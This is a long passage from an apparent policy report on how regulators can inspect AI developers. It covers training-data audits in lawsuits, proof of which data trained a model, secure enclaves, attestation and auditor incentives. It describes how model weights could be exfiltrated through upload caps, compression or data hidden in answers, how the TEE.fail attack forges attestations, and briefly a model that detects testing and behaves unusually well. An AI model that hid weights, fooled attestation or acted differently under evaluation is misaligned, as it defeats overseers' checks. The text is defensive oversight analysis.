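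The audit began with a tip from another researcher, who had noticed suspicious keywords in the captions of a public dataset, Fortune (2023) reported. Thiel then designed the search. Both steps were possible because LAION had published its list. Stanford scanned no other dataset for the report, and outsiders couldn't have searched the private data of a company like OpenAI in the same way.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from its partners, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found and outsiders had validated. Stanford had suspected more instances, 3,226 in all. Some of those may have been false alarms, and others may have been real images that nobody had yet put on a list. 404 Media quotes LAION's scientific lead as saying that the new version was clean of links to suspected material known to its partners. An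 inspector with the same lists could check that claim, but nobody could check a claim that the dataset contained no illegal images at all. Cleaning the dataset did not change models that had already been trained on the old version.

### The newspapers' search of OpenAI's data

Courts have ordered the most thorough publicly known inspections of a closed developer's training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, other news organisations sued later, and the court combined the cases. The newspapers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used.

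In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It offered a supervised room in San Francisco where the newspapers' lawyers and experts could search the data themselves on laptops. The lawyers and experts complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress.

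That November, after the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines, according to a court filing reported in The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. According to OpenAI, no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again. On either account, the lawyers' work was stored on a machine that OpenAI controlled. A regulator should insist on keeping its own copy of its search results, even if it can't take the training data away.

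The more serious dispute is whether the search had to be so difficult. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content, starting before the first of them sued, and had developed search tools in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They say this emerged only when an OpenAI employee testified for a second time, in April 2026. In her *Opinion & Order*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2026) had found him insufficiently prepared the first time.

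OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In August the company told the court that the newspapers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The sanctions motion was still pending in September. Whoever is right, a regulator could save a lot of time by first asking a developer which searches it has already run on its data, and with what tools.

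Despite the difficulties, the search produced results that tests of the model could not have. According to a summary of the September filings by the trade publication PPC Land, the newspapers' claims cover 10.8 million works, and their experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of them in training. OpenAI says there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million. The experts also tried to make the models reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some non-public models. By OpenAI's count, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, or at most about 280,000. That is less than a twentieth of the number the experts say they found by searching the data.

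OpenAI argues that its products don't replace newspapers because they rarely copy newspaper articles. Its expert found only 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That may help its legal defence, but it isn't evidence that the articles were absent from the training data.

Even with the data available, the experts had to decide what counts as a match, because web pages change and extraction software drops or adds words. The Times and the Daily News group seek an immediate ruling only on articles that share a run of 16 words with OpenAI's copy and have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in it. A looser rule would find more copies, but also more articles that only quote the same press release. A regulator's findings would mean little unless it published a rule like this.

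The sample of 20 million conversations was also disputed. The newspapers say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations originally selected because it had continued deleting logs, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI used an AI tool to redact the sample for privacy and delivered it with over 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. The judge called the result "unusable". In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An inspector should draw any sample independently and test the redaction on a small batch first.

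When Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the court had not yet decided whether the training was lawful. Both sides had asked in September for a ruling without a trial on whether it was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. In November the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

### Download records and pirated books

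In June 2025, the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. He ruled that training on books was fair use and that scanning the purchased copies was lawful, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement by any AI company so far.

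The purchase and download records showed which copies Anthropic had paid for. No test of Claude could have shown this. Some titles may have been in both the purchased and the downloaded collections, and a search of their text would have found identical sentences in both copies.

Authors suing OpenAI make a similar claim, and in their case the datasets no longer exist. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) alleges that OpenAI employees downloaded books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2018 and again later. It says that OpenAI's internal names for two datasets referred to LibGen, and that the company changed them to "Books1" and "Books2" in its published paper on GPT-3. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI doesn't dispute copying their works and relies on fair use.

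OpenAI deleted both datasets in 2022, before anyone had sued. Briefly's *NYC judge* reports that OpenAI first said it deleted them because it was no longer using them, and that it says it has never deleted any other training datasets. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she thought the messages were likely to show whether any infringement was wilful.

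An inspector who asked OpenAI for the two datasets in 2023 would have received nothing, although other records of the downloads survived. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep a list of every file they train on, with its source, date and hash, even after they delete the file. At 100 bytes per entry, a list of 10 billion files would take one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

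### Opt-outs, paywalls and private chats

Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. To check whether a developer respected such a request, an inspector needs the version of the file from the day the crawler visited. A current copy doesn't help, because many publishers began blocking AI crawlers only after ChatGPT became popular.

Developers also get much of their web text from others. In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that it had used data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, and that Common Crawl's own policy on robots.txt applied to that data. OpenAI also said that it had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains and had not bypassed paywalls, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

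An inspector would have to check these three claims in different places. Common Crawl, rather than OpenAI, has the records of its crawler's visits. OpenAI should have a dated copy of the blocklist, and an inspector could search the dataset for the blocked domains, but that search would miss copies of the articles on other websites. The statement about paywalls could be true even if the dataset contains many subscriber-only articles. Common Crawl's software never runs the code that some sites use to check for a subscription, so it can collect the full text without OpenAI bypassing anything.

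The newspapers say that OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles under a licence that allowed only non-commercial work in linguistics. OpenAI replies that it didn't fine-tune GPT-3 on the collection. A regulator would need OpenAI's training records to find out how it used the articles, because the licence shows only which uses were allowed.

An inspector can compare the accounts that refused training with the accounts whose chats are in the training files only if the chats are still linked to accounts. Companies often remove names and account numbers before training to protect privacy, and after that nobody can tell whether a given chat came from someone who had refused. An inspector should therefore examine the earlier step, where software selects which chats to copy based on each user's setting. The developer could also keep a separate, protected list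 that links chats to accounts for a limited time.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got further than any other European regulator in penalising a developer over training data. It banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023 and lifted the ban in April in exchange for a list of changes. It sent OpenAI written questions in April and October. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million after finding, among other things, that OpenAI had used people's personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported.

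The Garante's published steps were mostly letters and a hearing, and its main finding about training didn't require a search of the data. EU data protection law makes a company responsible for showing that it complies, and the Garante concluded that OpenAI had failed to prove that it had identified a legal basis for the training before it started. When the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, a missing document can be enough to establish a breach. This method takes few resources and relies only on documents, but the Garante couldn't have used it to find out whose data was in the training set or how well OpenAI had filtered it.

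On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the Garante's fine on OpenAI. The judge, Colla (2026), ruled that the case should have moved to the Irish regulator once OpenAI had an established office in Ireland, which the regulator recognised in February 2024. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. It had already sent Ireland its files on the violations that were continuing.

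The judge annulled the fine on the question of which authority was competent, so the ruling leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) goes too far in treating the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. But the ruling means that three years after the ban, Europe had no fine in force against a developer for how it trained a generative model.

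### The EU's public summary

In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. Developers must give the size of the data in broad bands, name the large public datasets they used, and state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models. For web data they crawled, they must name their crawlers, give the dates of collection, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. Developers must also describe how they dealt with opt-outs and illegal content.

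A large newspaper can probably find its domain in such a list, but a local paper or a personal blog is unlikely to appear, because a developer that crawled a million domains would list only 100,000 of them. Novelists can't check for their books, because the template doesn't require developers to list individual works. The summary also doesn't have to name the companies that licensed data to the developer or show how much illegal or personal material the filters missed.

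A dataset's name may not show where its data came from. If a summary had listed "Books1" and "Books2", for example, a reader would have learned almost nothing about the source of the books.

The summary is more useful to an inspector who can see the data. They could rank the domains in the dataset by volume, compare the result with the published list, and see fairly quickly whether the developer had left out an embarrassing source. But the Act requires summaries only for general-purpose models, and the AI Office may have no right to see the datasets used to train them.

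### Proving which data trained a model

An inspector who receives a complete dataset still has to trust that the model was trained on it. A company could remove pirated books from the data after training and hand over the rest.

The simplest precaution is for the developer to compute a hash of each training data file when training begins and deposit the hashes with the regulator. If the developer later changes a file, its hash will no longer match. Matching hashes prove that the files haven't changed, but they don't prove that the model trained on them, or that it trained on nothing else.

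Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check what data a model was trained on in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer keeps a full training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code, the random numbers, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The inspector picks two checkpoints, continues training from the first on the data listed between them, and checks whether the result is close to the second.

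Their other test is a form of membership inference. For a short time after training on a batch of data, a model predicts that batch unusually well, so each checkpoint should have a lower loss on the data just before it in the transcript than on the data just after it. If it doesn't, the developer probably listed data that it didn't use. In their experiments, the tests caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on earlier methods of this kind.

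These methods have practical limits. Computer chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so a rerun gives slightly different weights even when the developer has been honest. If inspectors accept small differences, they also leave some room for cheating. Small hidden datasets are also hard to catch. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 stretches, the developer secretly used pirated books in ten of them, and the inspector reruns 20 at random. The chance that the inspector misses all ten is about 0.99^20, or 82%. If the original training cost $500 million, those 20 reruns would cost about $10 million.

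The method also works only if the developer has kept the transcript from the start. Even an accurate transcript can leave out where the data originally came from. A company could train one model on pirated books, have it write millions of pages, and train a second model only on those pages. The second model's transcript would list no pirated books, and an inspector would have to ask for the first model's records to find them.

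## Whether access can be given without leaking secrets

An inspector who wants to rerun part of a developer's training needs the weights, data and code, which the developer most wants to keep secret. The developer can let the inspector work in a guarded room on its premises or connect remotely to its servers, or it can give the regulator a copy of the model. A newer option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which the chip encrypts whatever it is processing. The developer supplies the weights and the inspector supplies the test, and neither should be able to read the other's material.

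| Arrangement | Main theft risk | Who could tamper with the test | Speed and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded room at the developer's site | Inspectors remember what they read | The developer, which runs the machines | Full depth; travel and supervision take time |
| Remote access to the developer's servers | Thieves use an inspector's account; results give away weights | The developer | Quick; only experiments that the interface allows |
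| Copy held by the regulator | Hackers or insiders take the weights from the regulator | The developer, by handing over a different model | Full depth; expensive hardware; live filters may be missing |
| Secure enclave | Someone defeats the chip's protection or hides a leak in the software | Whoever can physically reach the machine | Little extra computing on modern chips; slow approval of each program |

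### Rooms, connections and copies

An inspector in a guarded room can run any white-box test at full speed, and guards can stop anyone from leaving with a disk. Casper and colleagues point out that nuclear inspection already works this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit the facilities. But the developer owns the machines in the room, so it can watch the inspector's work or substitute a better-behaved model. Britain's Huawei centre had a similar weakness, since it depended on Huawei for the code it reviewed.

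Remote access lets an inspector test a model without travelling. The inspector writes an experiment, such as fine-tuning the model or calculating an attack on it, and the developer's servers run it and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access because the inspector can do nearly everything except copy the weights. In another version they describe, the inspector develops the experiment on a mock model, then submits it to run on the real one.

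The results an inspector sees can reveal more than the developer intended. In one layer of a model, the weights *W* turn a list of numbers *x* into another list, *y* = *Wx*. An inspector who sees enough pairs of *x* and *y* can find *W* by solving simultaneous equations. If the layer takes 10,000 inputs, 10,000 suitable pairs are enough. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets developers object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection. A regulator would need that procedure to be quick, or developers could use it to stall.

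Remote accounts are also a target for thieves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) singles out stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test has ended. The report, written for the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, recommends hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. It covers private evaluators rather than regulators, but a thief could exploit a regulator's account in the same way.

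If the regulator holds its own copy of the model, the developer can't watch the tests or change the model halfway through. But a second copy gives thieves a second place to steal it from. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Developers have been wary of handing out copies. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

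### How long it takes to steal a model

Weights have one natural protection, which is their size. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the developer caps the outgoing connection at 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed this kind of cap and noted that it wouldn't protect what spies usually steal, such as emails or source code, because those files are small. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes a preliminary version in use. The company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and its security software can block unusual traffic.

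A thief can shorten the 23 days by compressing the weights. Everyday compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small open model to a sixteenth of its size this way and lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a general knowledge test. They found signs that large models may compress further, perhaps a hundredfold. The theft would take about a day and a half at sixteenfold compression and less than six hours at a hundredfold.

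The shorter time makes the thief much harder to catch. If the developer has a probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 5%, a theft that takes 23 days succeeds about 31% of the time, and one that takes a day and a half succeeds about 93% of the time.

The developer can set the cap far lower for an inspection, because an inspector needs to take away only results, whereas a server that answers customers has to send out a great deal of data. At 10 megabytes a day, copying out even a model compressed a hundredfold would take 2,000 days. The industry's fear of theft by inspectors is therefore less persuasive, as long as the weights stay on the developer's premises.

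A thief who has taken over a server that answers customers could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, catch this by rerunning answers on a separate, trusted server. A model picks each word partly at random, but if the trusted server uses the same random numbers, it should nearly always pick the same words. Hiding data changes the word choices, so the two answers would differ. They estimate that their check would stretch the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Compressing the weights would shorten that time too.

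### Secrets that fit on a page

No realistic cap on data transfer would stop an inspector from leaking how a model is trained. A description of the method might fill ten pages, or about 30 kilobytes of text, which could be sent in 0.03 seconds at 1 megabyte a second. An inspector with a good memory could memorize it and wouldn't need the connection.

Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for a competitor learning enough about a model's training methods and data to build something similar, without ever getting the weights. They rate access to training data and methods as a high risk for this, and reading the weights as only a medium one. The ratings are the judgement of experts at a series of workshops, so they are indicative at best, but they suggest that a regulator who avoids the weights and asks only for documents may be asking for something more sensitive.

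The developer's own staff can leak the same secrets. In 2025, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another and new hires bring what they know. A contract can bar an auditor from working for a competitor, though many good auditors might then turn down the job.

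The simplest protection is to limit how many people see secret information and how much of it they see. The Star reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, yet they have found serious faults in safeguards. An inspector checking whether a filter removed phone numbers needs the filter's code and the data, but not the details of the rest of the training. Trade-secret law can punish someone who leaks those details, but competitors who have seen them will still know them.

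Regulators can answer some questions without anyone reading the secret material. A program in an enclave could count the phone numbers in a dataset and release only the total. Brundage and colleagues suggest research on using AI to analyse sensitive documents privately, which might allow similar checks on memos and design notes. Such a check seems a poor basis for a fine, because the inspector would have to trust the AI's analysis of a document that no outsider had seen.

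### Showing that the tested model is the deployed one

A hash of the weights can identify a model, but a developer could send the regulator the hash of the tested model while running another one. The regulator therefore also needs evidence of which file the servers have loaded. A chip can provide this through attestation, a signed statement of what it is running. Trask and colleagues explain how an inspector can come to trust the chip, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from the test to the deployed product.

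1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing statements. The manufacturer also issues certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The chip signs the list of hashes together with a random number that the inspector has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
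3. The inspector compares these hashes with the ones they expect. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild the software and work out the right hashes independently.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the inspector sends in the encrypted test. The software hashes both and runs the test. The chip then signs a statement that links the two hashes to the result, and the software publishes it in a public log.
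5. The developer also runs its public service in enclaves. Before answering anyone, the software there hashes the weights it has been given and stops if they don't match the tested ones. A customer can ask for a signed statement along with an answer.

Large models run mainly on graphics chips (GPUs), which need their own identity. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an Nvidia GPU has its own built-in key and signs a report on its firmware, which the user can check before sending the GPU any work.

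The match covers only what the software hashes. If it hashes only the weights, a developer could pass the check after switching off every filter. The inspector should therefore also insist on hashes of the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, preferably separate ones, so that a change to one shows up without casting doubt on the rest. This would be a good way to detect configuration drift, but it would create a lot of work, because companies adjust these settings all the time and somebody would have to approve each new hash.

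Developers often serve customers a version of the model with its weights rounded to save memory, which changes its hash. Schnabl and colleagues handle this by doing the rounding inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the rounded version came from the original. The statement doesn't prove that the two behave the same, so an inspector should test the version that customers get. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, a rounded model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original, although the two setups also differed in other ways.

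A dishonest developer could also keep some attested servers for people who ask for a signature and send everyone else to different ones. Inspectors could use undercover accounts to look for this deception, which would be harder to carry out if ordinary customers' software checked signatures automatically, as web browsers do.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and a cheaper check

Attestation requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else, removes that requirement. The developer publishes a hash of its weights and then proves that a model with those weights produced a particular answer to a given question. The inspector can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

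Rinberg and colleagues put the time needed for a proof at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of LLaMA 2, which dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. At 1,000 seconds per token, proving one 500-token answer takes nearly six days, and proving 10,000 such answers would take one machine about 158 years. Regulators could reserve the method for a few disputed answers, or for much smaller models such as a simple credit scorer.

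These proofs also protect only the developer's secrets, not the inspector's. The developer has to compute the proof and normally needs to see the inspector's test question to do so.

The rerunning method that Rinberg and colleagues use against theft takes much less computation and can also show which model gave an answer. An inspector could collect answers through an undercover account, then rerun them on a reference copy in the developer's guarded room. Rinberg and colleagues report that a closely related method can distinguish a model from a version rounded to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The developer has to disclose the random numbers used to generate each answer, and the inspector has to trust the reference copy, but the method doesn't need an enclave or a mathematical proof.

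### When the developer can see the test

An inspector who tests a model through an ordinary API sends every question to the developer in readable form. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to letting a student see the exam paper in advance. Suppose an inspector sends 1,000 dangerous requests and the model answers 100 of them. If the developer trains the model to refuse those 100, a second run of the same test will look perfect, but the model may still answer one in ten new dangerous requests.

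Test questions can end up in training data without any dishonesty, because developers collect so much text. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. Developers usually promise not to keep an evaluator's questions, and the European Commission can order them to switch off logging, but either way the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply. An enclave can enforce the promise by technical means.

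If a developer can retake a test, the regulator should record every attempt as well as keep the questions secret. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score.

Secrecy also stops a developer from fixing faults it isn't allowed to see. Much of the improvement in OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 came from detailed reports that government testers sent the company. Some safeguards don't work at all on hidden traffic, because staff can't review conversations or ban accounts they can't see. It would make sense to run the test secretly, then show the developer the failures and keep some questions unused to check the repairs.

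### What the pilots measured

Schnabl and colleagues built their system on Amazon's cloud, using enclaves without GPUs. They ran a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, each rounded to four bits, on 500 questions from each of three standard tests.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

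Running the test in the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor. It cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU and was about 100 times slower, mostly because the enclave had no GPU rather than because of the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a small pilot on a protected GPU with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. It used OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets people run approved programs on data they can't see. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the program took the rest. The pilot used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for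 Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the government's questions.

A half-hour wait for approval is reasonable for a fixed test but much worse for white-box research, where each experiment depends on the last. An inspector who wanted to run 20 experiments would spend more than nine hours waiting for approval, unless the two sides agreed in advance on a class of permitted programs.

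In August 2026, Google announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from the reserve of a safety test by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The model ran in an enclave on Google's cloud with a single Nvidia H100 GPU.

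In their technical report, Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing, as they had in 2024.

The evaluators had much better protection than an ordinary API offers, but they had to trust Google at several points where the design was supposed to make trust unnecessary. Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google couldn't see the test questions, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same claim, but the technical report qualifies it. The original plan was to let Google black out secret parts of its code, provided that those parts called only functions on an approved list, none of which could send data out. Gemini relied on too many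 of Google's private functions for this to work, so the enclave ran some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models. A model with 2 terabytes of weights needs at least 25 H100s to store them, and those chips have to exchange data constantly. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that protects the links, so confidential computing may soon be practical for the largest models. In January, Brundage and colleagues still thought the technique needed significant gains in efficiency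 before it would suit frontier models.

Governments are paying for some of this work. NIST has a research agreement with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft, which should inform voluntary standards. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* call describes a joint research programme on protecting weights without slowing models down.

Someone also has to check the software that runs in the enclave, since a signature doesn't make faulty software safe. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing users' data in protected servers. Even so, the review didn't cover the underlying platform of AMD chips. A regulator could probably review later versions faster by checking only the changes.

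### What a signature can't show

An attestation can be valid even when the test is useless. If a regulator asks a model 500 easy questions, the chip will sign the high score. It will also sign the result if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves unusually well, because the weights and software are still the correct ones.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain dangerous models by shutting down if a model altered its own weights or software, since the hash would no longer match. The software would have to keep computing new hashes as it ran, because the hashes normally describe only what the machine loaded when it started.

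The hardware's protections can also be broken. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works against the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attacker places a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot and also takes control of the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes. SecurityWeek reports that it can extract the keys that sign attestations, and that the attacker can then run AI programs with no protection while still passing Nvidia's check.

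The attacker has to touch the machine, so a remote spy can't use this method alone. Whoever runs the data centre is best placed to use it. If that is the developer, it could read the test questions or sign a false statement about which model it ran. If it is the regulator, a corrupt official could take the weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them, but a thief could then get the weights by breaking only one. For a test that could lead to a fine, it may be better to use one machine in a building that belongs to neither side, with seals on its case and both sides' cameras pointed at it.

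## Who should inspect

An enclave can prove that a test ran on the right model, but someone still has to choose the test, interpret the result and decide what to report. A regulator can give this work to its own staff, as it does in a regulatory sandbox, or to outside experts it appoints. It can also rely on auditors the developer hires, or station inspectors inside the company.

| Inspector | Who pays | Best argument | Main weakness |
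|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Taxpayers | Legal powers; no need to please the developer | Too few experts; pressure from politicians |
| Experts appointed by government | Usually taxpayers | Rare skills, hired for one case | Many have worked with developers; they may want more government work |
| Auditors hired by the developer | The developer | Quick to arrange at many companies at once | The client can pick somebody easier next time |
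| Inspectors inside the company | Varies | They see what happens between releases | They may start to think like their hosts |

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen auditors hired by the developer. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company committed to four layers of checks:

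1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, during training and after release, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

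The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time (WebIndia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

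The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
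| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Auditors hired by the developer have advantages. A company can sign a contract within weeks, whereas a new inspectorate would need a law, a budget and probably a year or more of recruiting. Developers may also show more to auditors bound by a contract the developers helped to write. Financial auditing is similar, in that companies pay the accountants who check their books and investors mostly rely on the result. But those accountants have to follow detailed standards, and in 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord provides for neither detailed standards nor a public body to inspect AI auditors.

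The promise also sets no minimum level of access. A company could hire an auditor on time, give it only black-box access, and still keep the promise.

The standard is also vague. Under the wording in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a filter with a very lax threshold was operating as intended. The timetable makes this worse, because the auditor is due a month before the company's own minimum standards. Stan adds that the audit has no completion deadline, so the board committee may well hold its January meeting without a finished audit.

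The accord doesn't require the auditor to tell the government what it finds. The administration's task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But a good auditor should find weaknesses before they cause an incident, and only the auditor and the board might know about those.

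### Who pays the auditor: the trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the inspector comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting plants there had to choose and pay an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

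Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants stayed under the old system.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as you would expect if they were altering results to help plants pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

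Both groups of auditors had the same access to the chimneys, so access can't explain the difference. Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that incentives affect whether an auditor reports truthfully, even when access stays the same.

The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The fixed fee was also higher than plants usually paid, so auditors could better afford to measure carefully. A chimney reading is also easy to check, since a second engineer can repeat it a few days later. A regulator could likewise repeat an AI auditor's attacks on a saved copy of the model and its filters, but would find it harder to check the auditor's judgement that staff follow the escalation procedure properly.

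A regulator wouldn't need to repeat every test. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten results and the regulator repeats one test in five, chosen at random. The chance that the regulator misses all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

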